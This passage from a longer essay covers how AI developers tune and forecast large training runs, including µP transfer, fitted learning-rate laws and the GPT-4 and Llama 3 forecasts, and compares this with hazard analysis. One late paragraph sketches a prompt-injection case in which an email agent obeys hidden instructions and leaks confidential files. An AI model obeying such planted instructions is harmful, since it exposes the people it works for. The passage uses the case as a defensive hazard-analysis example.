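Yang and colleagues first compared transfer with direct tuning on a translation model with 40 million parameters. The same compute allowed five trials on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide, and they repeated each search 25 times. Transfer gave a median BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 35.33, against 35.00 for direct tuning. The difference was larger at the 25th percentile, 35.27 against 33.62, because a search with only five trials sometimes found no good settings. When they copied the small model's settings without µP, training diverged.

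For the large test, they chose the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer. They trained it 467 times with random combinations of six hyperparameters, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The large model then trained on 300 billion tokens. The cost of tuning relative to the large run was

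40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) = 6.5%

which the paper gives as 7%. The table compares the result with published scores for GPT-3 models of the same size and about twice the size. HellaSwag is a test of choosing a sensible continuation, LAMBADA of predicting the last word of a passage, and TriviaQA of factual knowledge.

| Test (% correct) | 6.7 billion, µP | 6.7 billion, published | 13 billion, published |
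|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, no worked examples | 72.0 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no worked examples | 73.5 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several worked examples | 74.7 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| TriviaQA, no worked examples | 47.0 | 38.7 | 41.8 |

On most tests the new model was about as good as the one with twice as many parameters. Better hyperparameters may not fully explain this. Yang and colleagues also trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model with the original settings. Its loss was 2.03, compared with 1.98 for the µP model, but they discovered afterwards that the two models represented the positions of tokens differently. The µP model had also diverged repeatedly until they switched it from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, while the comparison model used 16-bit throughout. The experiment is good evidence that a search using 7% as much compute as the training run can find settings at least as good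 as those of an expert team, but it doesn't show how much µP contributed.

### Fitting a formula instead

The other approach keeps the standard setup, measures the best learning rate in small training runs and extrapolates it to larger ones, much as a scaling law does for loss. DeepSeek did this in 2024, and other groups have since fitted power laws relating the best learning rate to model size and the amount of training text. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a new fit and compares it directly with µP.

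They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a small part of the network. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 120 billion tokens, choosing from seven learning rates. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate. Instead of training for longer, they fitted a power law to the loss over the course of training and extrapolated it to 500 billion tokens. The best learning rate was proportional to N^−0.22 × D^−0.35, where N is the model's size and D is the number of training tokens. A model ten times larger therefore needs a learning rate about 40% lower, and a run on ten times as much text needs one about 55% lower.

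Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using either the fitted rate or settings transferred by µP from a proxy with 2 billion parameters. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a final stage of training on high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 43.5% of MMLU questions correctly with the fitted rate and 42.2% with µP. On a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. These are small differences between single models, but they all favour the fitted rate, even though µP had extra rules for mixture-of-experts models and training length.

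Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer designs have removed the problem µP was meant to solve. Their models rescale queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, a step called QK-Norm. Under standard settings, neither the attention scores nor the outputs grew uncontrollably as the models got wider. When they left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the attention scores grew with width. They tested only mixture-of-experts models and one learning-rate schedule.

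### Depth, weight decay and training length

The derivation of µP covers only width, but large models are usually also deeper and train for longer. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that the learning rate often transferred across depth too. It did not transfer reliably in an older type of Transformer, and even in the newer type the best starting scale of the weights changed with depth.

In a Transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total of activations, so more layers mean more additions. In 2025, Dey and colleagues published an extension called CompleteP, which divides each layer's contribution by the increase in depth. If the proxy has 8 layers and the large model has 32, each contribution in the large model counts a quarter as much. Chickering and colleagues derived the same rule in a different way. They say that it contradicts an earlier depth rule from the Tensor Programs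 series, but that extensive experiments support it. The correction may not always matter. Seo and colleagues used only the original rules and found the same best learning rate from 4 to 32 layers in eight designs. However, they tried rates about a factor of three apart, so they would have missed a smaller drift.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, is harder to transfer. In the usual software, this fraction is the learning rate times a weight-decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a setting of 0.1, each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step. In the example above, µP lowers the learning rate of the hidden layers by a factor of 32, which would weaken the decay by the same factor. Chickering and colleagues therefore raise the setting in proportion to width, in this case from 0.1 to 3.2, so that each weight still shrinks by 0.1% per step.

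That rule assumes that both models train for the same number of steps. At a decay of 0.1% per step, most of a weight's old value is gone after about 1,000 steps. A network 32 times as wide has about 1,000 times as many parameters at the same depth, so a compute-optimal run would need about 1,000 times as many steps at the same batch size. For the old value to fade over the same share of the run, the decay per step has to fall as 1/n² with width n. When Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tried this in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, the best learning rate drifted less, but the loss curve around it still changed shape with width. They consider the right rule an open question.

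Training length is also where µP's theory is furthest from practice. The theory describes a network that grows ever wider while the number of training steps stays fixed, but in real runs the number of steps is large compared with the width. For the GPT-3 test, Yang and colleagues checked that 4 billion and 16 billion tokens gave similar best settings, then used those settings for 300 billion. By the exponent Zhou and colleagues found, the best learning rate for 300 billion tokens would be about a third of the best for 16 billion. Zhou and colleagues used different models and a different schedule from the GPT-3 test, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests the µP model could have done better with a lower learning rate.

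### Which part of µP matters

Kalra and Barkeshli asked which of µP's rules produce the benefit. They started from a version of the standard setup in which one learning rate for the whole network falls in proportion to 1/n. This is already right for the hidden layers, and leaves four differences from µP:

- the learning rate of the embedding
- the learning rate of the normalisation layers
- the starting size of the output weights
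- the scaling of attention

They tested all 16 combinations on Transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about 1 billion parameters.

Changing the embedding's learning rate alone made the standard setup transfer about as well as µP. Without this change, training was unstable near the best learning rate, and a smooth formula for the loss fitted about three times worse than under µP. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the embedding's learning early in a µP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher. That is a large increase, since by the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, Gopher's wrong size raised its loss by only about 0.03. They point out that it is odd for a layer that learns too slowly to make training unstable, and they do not fully explain it. The starting size of the output weights made almost no difference, probably because the learning-rate warm-up gives the network time to adjust.

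The GPT-3 experiment gives slight evidence of the same result. Most of the six hyperparameters hardly mattered, but Yang and colleagues got better results by multiplying the embedding's output by 10. With Adam, this has the same effect as starting with embedding weights ten times larger and training them at ten times the learning rate.

Zhou and colleagues, however, tuned separate learning rates for the embedding, router, hidden layers and output, and gained almost nothing over a single well-chosen rate. The two studies may disagree because they covered different ranges of width. Zhou and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth fixed, so the number of parameters grew roughly as the cube of the width, and the largest of their four models was less than twice as wide as the smallest. Kalra and Barkeshli's widths spanned a factor of 16, and over that range an embedding rate that falls with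 width becomes far too low. QK-Norm may also be part of the reason. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models. Kalra and Barkeshli also trained each configuration only once, on one dataset.

Weight decay is another candidate. Seo and colleagues report that Kosson and colleagues concluded it does most of the stabilising in Transformers trained on about 20 billion tokens. In Seo and colleagues' own runs, removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%, but those runs were too short for it to have its full effect.

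### When transfer saves compute

Soufiane Hayou proved that in linear networks under µP, the best learning rate settles at a fixed value above zero as the width grows. A linear network has no non-linear steps between layers, so it can only multiply its inputs by constants and add them up, however many layers it has. Transformers have non-linear steps, so the proof does not cover them. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* adds that transfer can fail to save compute even when the best rate settles, if it settles too slowly.

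The paper shows that tuning a small model and transferring the result beats tuning the large one directly if the best learning rate converges fast enough as width grows. Suppose that the lowest loss at width n exceeds its large-width limit by an amount proportional to n^−α, and that the best learning rate differs from its own limit by an amount proportional to n^−β. Near its lowest point the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so the penalty for a wrong learning rate is proportional to the square of the error, or n^−2β. Transfer is better when 2β is greater than α. If α and β were both 1, for example, making the small model 32 times as wide would bring its lowest loss 32 times closer to the limit, but would make the penalty for using its learning rate in a very large model about 1,000 times smaller.

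µP does not guarantee that this condition holds. In one artificial problem in the same paper, a two-layer network under µP had a stable best learning rate until the width reached 8,192, where it jumped. Anyone who had tuned narrower networks would have chosen a clearly worse rate for the wider ones, with no warning from the earlier results.

Language models seem to be a favourable case, and the paper offers a possible reason. It splits each network's progress into two parts, one from the few directions of change that lower the loss most and one from all the rest. In Transformers trained with Adam, the first part accounts for most of the fall in loss and is nearly the same at every width, so it largely determines the best learning rate. The second part improves with width and comes mostly from harder examples. Yang and colleagues had already noticed that something like this must be true, since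 if the proxy learned everything the large model does, there would be no reason to train the large model. A developer can therefore find a good learning rate from a proxy that fails at most of the hard examples the large model will learn, but it gives much less information about what the large model will be able to do.

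## Forecasting the result of a large run

Once a developer has chosen the size of the model, the amount of text and the hyperparameters, it can predict the loss that the full run will reach. The forecast shows roughly what the developer will get for the compute. Engineers can also compare it with the actual loss, and a loss well above the forecast suggests that something has gone wrong. Developers have had much less success in predicting how well the model will do the tasks that customers pay for.

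### A ladder of small models

The developer trains a series of small models, often called a ladder, in which each model uses several times the compute of the one before. All of them follow one recipe, with the same data mix, the same architecture and hyperparameters that change with size according to fixed rules such as µP. The developer measures the final loss of each model on the same held-out text and fits the curve

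L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the Chinchilla formula with model size and data both at their best values for each budget. The constant c equals E, the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The constant b is negative and determines how fast the rest of the loss falls; it is about −0.18 in the re-fit. The developer then puts the large run's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

Extrapolating from small models works only if they are well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They chose hyperparameters by random search and varied the number of combinations they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could see no law. With 64, they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models are harder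 to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

According to Lourie and colleagues, if the losses of the small models do not fall on a smooth curve, the hyperparameters, the model or the code probably has a fault. The same reasoning applies to the large run. If the small models' losses do fall on a smooth curve but the large model's loss is above it, either the curve was wrong or the large run has a fault that the small ones did not have, and the forecast alone does not show which.

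### How errors grow with distance

Suppose the true law is L = 1.8 + 0.8C^−0.18, with compute C measured in multiples of the largest small run. One developer estimates the exponent b as −0.20 and gets the other two constants right. Another estimates the constant term c as 1.7, and the other two constants shift in the fit to compensate, giving L = 1.7 + 0.9C^−0.166.

| Compute (largest small run = 1) | True loss | Predicted, b wrong | Predicted, c wrong |
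|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.600 | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| 10 | 2.329 | 2.305 | 2.314 |
| 100 | 2.149 | 2.118 | 2.119 |
| 1,000 | 2.031 | 2.001 | 1.986 |
| 10,000 | 1.952 | 1.927 | 1.895 |

When only b is wrong, the error in the predicted loss stops growing after a few hundred times the compute, because the part of the loss that b affects is shrinking. The compute needed to reach the predicted loss still grows relative to the plan, from 1.3 times the planned amount at a distance of 10 to 2.8 times at 10,000. This error is easy to catch, however, because the wrong curve gives a loss that is 0.18 too high for a small run with a hundredth of the compute.

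The error in c is worse. Between that small run and the largest one, the wrong curve stays within 0.01 of the true losses, so the developer could easily mistake the difference for noise. At a distance of 10,000, the predicted loss is 0.057 too low, and reaching it would take 14 times the planned compute.

Lourie and colleagues found this problem when they fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs. The laws agreed well near the data but gave very different values of c. When they compared two places to put the normalisation layers in a Transformer, the better design at very large scale depended on whether each design had its own c or both shared one. Their small-scale laws were reliable across about one order of magnitude.

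### GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind, OpenAI's for GPT-4, extrapolated much further. OpenAI predicted loss on its own codebase, which was not in the training data, from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The prediction was accurate, even though this is the distance in the last row of the table, where a small mistake in c causes the largest error. OpenAI presented the result as a graph and did not give the size of the error.

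The company also tried to predict something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute:

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^−k

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The smaller models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the other forecasts were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

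The method works only on problems that every model in the ladder solves at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI suspected that the same law holds for all the problems but could not measure this. The method could therefore be used to predict how a skill would improve if small models already had it to some degree, but not when a skill would first appear.

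OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. The model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, even when the outcome makes a good bet look bad. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Llama 3

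Meta predicted test scores from compute in two steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP per run. The largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Meta extrapolated the equal-compute curves to estimate that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, then made the model slightly larger.

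To forecast the test scores, Meta first fitted a line relating training compute to the model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers. This loss is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. Meta then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy. The small models were too weak to show the upper part of that curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, the forecast was only slightly below the final score.

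This is a good result for such a long extrapolation, but accuracy on ARC Challenge was fairly easy to forecast. GPT-4 had answered 96% of the questions correctly a year earlier. Scores that high are near the top of an S-shaped curve, where accuracy changes little even if the loss on the correct answers is far from the forecast. Meta also needed stronger models from an earlier generation for the second step, and a developer whose model is far ahead of all earlier ones on some skill has no such models to use.

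### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) as its largest model so far. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025), Chen said that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all the models before it, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected. He added that OpenAI often stops large runs partway, diagnoses them and restarts them, and had also done so with GPT-4.

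OpenAI staff said in a podcast about the run that they began planning about a year before training and made several very large test runs to reduce the risk. During training they spent much of their time watching loss curves. In the extracts published in *GPT 4.5*, a speaker says that roughly half of the worrying signs turned out to be harmless. Another passage, quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, describes several faults that seemed unrelated. The staff voted on the likely cause, and the true one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, the public software library they were using, and fixing it removed all the symptoms.

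OpenAI's staff could predict the loss, but one of them said that lower loss brought greater intelligence in ["intangible, amazing, mysterious ways"]. According to Deciphr AI, the finished model had subtle abilities that nobody on the team had expected, and users liked it much more than the team had thought they would. Others were disappointed. tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a model about 50 times cheaper, and that OpenAI announced its withdrawal a month and a half after release. In either case, OpenAI had forecast the loss accurately without learning how valuable the product would be. The research organisation Epoch AI believes that OpenAI then shifted effort to post-training because extra compute brought better returns there.

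### Reinforcement learning

That shift made the older forecasts less useful, since a law for pretraining loss does not cover what reinforcement learning adds. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that does. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. They trained models on maths problems with answers that a program can check, and held back 1,000 problems from the same collection to measure progress. The pass rate on these problems followed an S-shaped curve:

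R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

In the largest test, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unsteady beginning, closely matched the rest of the run. It gave a ceiling of 0.645, which didn't change when more of the early data was removed. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data first gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem, then 0.74 after the additional data was removed.

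The test was less demanding than it sounds, because on the fitted curve (C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, B = 1.70) the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore had little room to depart from the forecast. A developer must also use half of the run's compute to get this forecast, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used a tiny fraction of its compute.

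Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to choose between training methods, and the curve is more useful for that. With some methods, the model improves quickly but has a low ceiling. Larger batches, for instance, slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 under an early version of their method. A developer who compared the methods only after a short run could pick the wrong one. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within 0.02 of each other, so the gains above are probably real.

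The curve does not predict every kind of failure. The starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers were reaching the length limit. The forecasts are for scores on problems like the ones in training. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the score on problems held back from training kept rising.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) later found similar limits. Both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fit its data very well, because the curve usually levels off only at amounts of compute that most developers never reach. Extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

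### Why scoring destroys the trend

Customers do not pay for low loss as such, so a developer deciding whether to fund a large run would like to forecast results on particular tasks. Even on simple multiple-choice tests, this is hard. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the way researchers calculate the score. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and followed each question through the steps of the calculation:

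1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of all the text it could produce. The logarithm of this probability improves steadily with compute.
2. The researcher divides it by the total probability of the answers on offer, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the logarithm in the first step was above 0.75. That share fell to about 40% after the second step, and fell further when the answers were scored as right or wrong.

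Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose the correct answer to a question with four options has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. A larger model might raise the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.4 but one wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.45, and so fail a question that the smaller model got right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together, but that for any given probability of the correct answer, those of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not remove the effect, because a shift between two wrong answers can change a score without any opposite shift to cancel it. To forecast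 accuracy, a developer would have to predict the probability of every wrong answer to every question.

### Does a law exist for most tasks?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell and followed a simple formula closely enough to allow extrapolation. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to use.

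The pattern also depended on experimental details. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study, and three behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a regular trend in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some irregular results may therefore come from poor measurement, and Lourie and colleagues say better techniques might make more tasks predictable.

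Researchers at Apple argued that a simpler technique already does. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if Q is 0.20 at some compute budget and α is 0.2, successive tenfold increases in compute raise Q to 0.36, 0.53, 0.67 and 0.77. The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula on runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K.

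In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 2.0% of the score on average. Two versions of the two-step method that Meta used missed by 6.4% and 6.7%, although they often fitted the smaller runs better. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that grow in the second. But they extrapolated by a factor of less than seven, while Meta's two-step forecast was nearly right over a factor of 3,800, so the comparison does not show which method is better for a very large run.

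The Apple result also has conditions. The fit left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above guessing, and it was unreliable below a compute threshold that varied by task. All the models were trained with one recipe and had no post-training. When the researchers trained models on web text without the added code and maths, those models did no better than chance on code and maths tests, even though the curves for other subjects were smooth. Like OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval, the method predicts how fast a skill will improve once small models have begun to show it.

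*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the histories of many published models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. It relies partly on accuracy from earlier in the run, so it can help once a run is under way but not in deciding whether to start one. The dispute continues. Two months after the Apple paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still called laws for benchmark performance "substantially noisier and less reliable" than laws for loss, though it acknowledged that simple power laws often work under controlled conditions.

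### Useful abilities and the role of incentives

Developers have strong commercial reasons to want these forecasts, and OpenAI, Meta and Apple have all worked on the problem. But the published methods need a fixed training recipe and small models that already have some of the skill, and most tests extrapolate only a short distance. An ability can therefore go unpredicted even when a developer would profit from predicting it, which supports the epistemic explanation.

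Developers can make some decisions without forecasting particular abilities. Lourie and colleagues report that when the pretraining data stays the same, models with equal loss have about equal abilities, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. A developer choosing between two architectures can therefore pick the one with the lower predicted loss and find out later what it can do. This method fails when the data changes and does not cover reinforcement learning, but it reduces the commercial pressure to forecast individual abilities. Companies may also have better unpublished forecasting methods, although comments by OpenAI's staff about GPT-4.5 suggest that they could still be surprised in 2025.

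These successful forecasts weaken the epistemic explanation for some skills. OpenAI could forecast pass rates on most of HumanEval in 2023, and Apple's formula predicted scores to within a few points on most of its benchmarks. If small models already show part of a dangerous skill and researchers have a test for it, a developer could attempt a rough forecast with the same methods.

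## Why developers adopted these methods

The argument about neglected hazards begins with the claim that developers rely on advance prediction where it saves compute. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and Meta's for Llama 3 leave little doubt that developers rely on it, but it is less clear that they do so to save compute. Loss forecasts are also easy to check and repeat, unlike most hazard predictions, and that may matter as much as the savings.

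### What the savings are worth

In one of the more detailed public estimates of training costs, Epoch AI calculated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. It multiplied an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the price of the hardware and its electricity, gave the same total. However, both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred partly from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement adds little certainty.

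Newer training runs are larger. According to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train, about twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. At Grok 4's price per calculation, that would cost almost $1 billion. But according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. One year of such improvement would lower the cost to about $650 million.

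The table applies percentages from earlier sections to a run that costs as much as Grok 4's.

| Item | Share of the run | Value at $490 million |
|---|---|---|
| Waste from dividing compute as DeepMind did for Gopher | 50% | $245 million |
| Waste from a model twice or half the best size | 16% | $78 million |
| Cost of a search like the one for the GPT-3 test of µP | 6.5% | $32 million |
| Cost of scaling runs and tuning like those of Porian and colleagues | 1/1,600 | $0.3 million |

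These values are rough because the percentages come from much smaller runs and do not apply to the part of Grok 4's cost spent on reinforcement learning. They also do not account for deliberate overtraining, which *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts at up to 100 times the Chinchilla optimum for frontier models. Still, a tenth of Gopher's waste would cover the scaling runs in the last row 80 times over.

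"Saving" is a slightly misleading word for some of this, because no developer would ever have spent the money otherwise. Yang and colleagues trained their small proxy 467 times. Running the same search on a model that costs $490 million to train would cost $229 billion. Without µP, a developer would guess the settings from experience and accept a worse model or a higher risk of a failed run. OpenAI said that a large part of the GPT-4 project went into developing training software that behaves predictably at different scales, primarily because extensive tuning at full scale was "not feasible". The company also wanted to check its forecasts against the final run to gain confidence in the training.

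Patel and Han similarly argue that the main contribution of research on model design in general was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, since training can become unstable or run out of memory as models and clusters grow. Each record run also requires engineers to work at a scale they haven't worked at before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

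Developers also don't spend less once they have better methods. DeepMind gave Chinchilla the same compute as Gopher and got a better model. Epoch AI finds that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, the $32 million in the table is about seven hours of spending. The main benefits of prediction are a better model from compute that developers would use anyway and fewer months lost to a bad run.

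Developers also spend heavily on evidence before they commit to a large training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for synthetic data, unreleased models and experiments, including those that prepare for a final run, which Epoch AI says are often called "derisking runs". Nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went to forecasting.

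### Which developers use which methods

Cerebras, a chip company, trained some of its Cerebras-GPT models with µP in 2023, and its researchers later helped develop CompleteP, which extends µP to depth. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a technique called MetaP for setting each layer's learning rate and the starting scale of the weights. Meta said the chosen settings transferred well across batch size, width, depth and the number of training tokens, but it did not give MetaP's rules in the announcement. DeepSeek instead fitted formulas for the learning rate and batch size in 2024. Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, call transfer by µP "widely adopted".

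Much less is known about the companies with the strongest models. OpenAI published its loss forecast for GPT-4 but withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Several of its researchers, including Pachocki, had helped write *Tensor Programs V*, so the company knew about µP, but it did not disclose in the GPT-4 report whether it had used it. Even the spending figures for Z.ai and MiniMax became public only because they were listing their shares. The public record therefore comes mostly from developers that release their models' weights, and it probably contains more successes than failures. It shows that several developers use these methods, but not how common the methods are.

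### A theory that developers did not use

If savings explain adoption, developers should have ignored theories that offered none. Worst-case bounds on generalization look like an example. Generalization is how well a model does on new data compared with its training data, and a worst-case bound guarantees that the difference stays below some limit, whatever the data look like. In a simple version, learning picks one of K possible models using n independent examples. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate on new data exceeds the error rate on the training data by at most

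√(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

A network with N parameters stored in 16 bits each can take K = 2^(16N) different forms, so ln K is about 11.1N. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the limit is 0.53, which means its rate of wrong guesses about the next token could be up to 53 percentage points higher on new text than on its training text. For Gopher the limit is 228 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Even the figure for Chinchilla is too optimistic, because the tokens in a text are not independent. In practice the error rates on new text and training text differ little, because these models saw most of their training text about once and had little chance to memorise it.

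The bound also leaves out how well the model does on its training data, so a developer could not have used it to choose a model's size. A theory that got the size right would have saved half of Gopher's compute. Developers therefore had a good financial reason to want an answer, and the theory failed because it was too inaccurate to provide one.

Statisticians have similar trouble with worst-case theory in their own field. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different methods are optimal by the usual worst-case standard, so that standard cannot show which to use. Some limits are also too pessimistic. For the problem of recovering a hidden pattern in p dimensions, a standard framework implies that efficient algorithms need about p³ samples, but known algorithms succeed with about p². With p = 100, and ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000,000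 samples compared with 10,000. Maleki and colleagues still consider such limits useful in practice because they can steer people away from whole classes of algorithms that cannot work.

A better test of the savings explanation would be a theory that is accurate but saves nothing. The closest example may be the tighter bounds that Lotfi and colleagues derived for language models in 2023. These bounds give a meaningful guarantee, but researchers can calculate them only after training the model. By then, a developer can test the model on held-out text, which takes little compute and gives a more precise answer. A lack of practical benefit is the more natural explanation for why developers have not adopted these bounds.

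### Fitted curves, derived rules and hazard analysis

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that it has anything to do with hazards. A scaling law summarises experiments, and a developer who uses one assumes only that a measured curve will continue. A warning that a future model may do something no model has ever done rests on argument alone, so an engineer can consistently trust scaling laws and dismiss the warning. Scaling laws even fit the bitter lesson rather well, since they are experimental findings about what more compute achieves. If the sceptic is right, the claim that developers "do not reject prior prediction as such" uses "prediction" for two very different things, and their use of scaling laws does not show that they are open to reasoning about dangers before there is evidence.

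This objection is largely correct about scaling laws, but it applies less well to µP. Yang and Hu started from requirements for how a network should behave and deduced how the learning rate must change with width, which they could in principle have done before anyone trained a network. Developers who use µP therefore act on a theoretical argument. However, they can test it first by comparing the best learning rates of two small models, and Zhou and colleagues preferred a fitted formula when it gave better results. Developers seem willing to use theory to decide what to try, as long as a small experiment can show whether it is wrong.

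In hazard analysis, engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would follow and what would stop it. For an AI agent that handles a company's email, one entry might be that a stranger's message contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them and sends confidential files outside the company. A possible barrier is to require a person's approval before the agent sends attachments. Analysts can write this entry before any such incident, and it is useful even if nobody can estimate how likely the incident is. But the list is hard to check. If the barrier works, the failure never happens, and nobody learns whether it would have happened without the barrier. Analysts may also discover that they left something out only after an accident.

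| Kind of prior prediction | Starting point | Test before the large run | Evidence that developers rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted regularity | Measurements of small models | Predict a somewhat larger model | Strong |
| Derived rule | Assumptions about how a network behaves | Compare small models of different sizes | Good, where tests confirm the rule |
| Hazard analysis | A description of the system and how it could fail | Often none | None from these methods |

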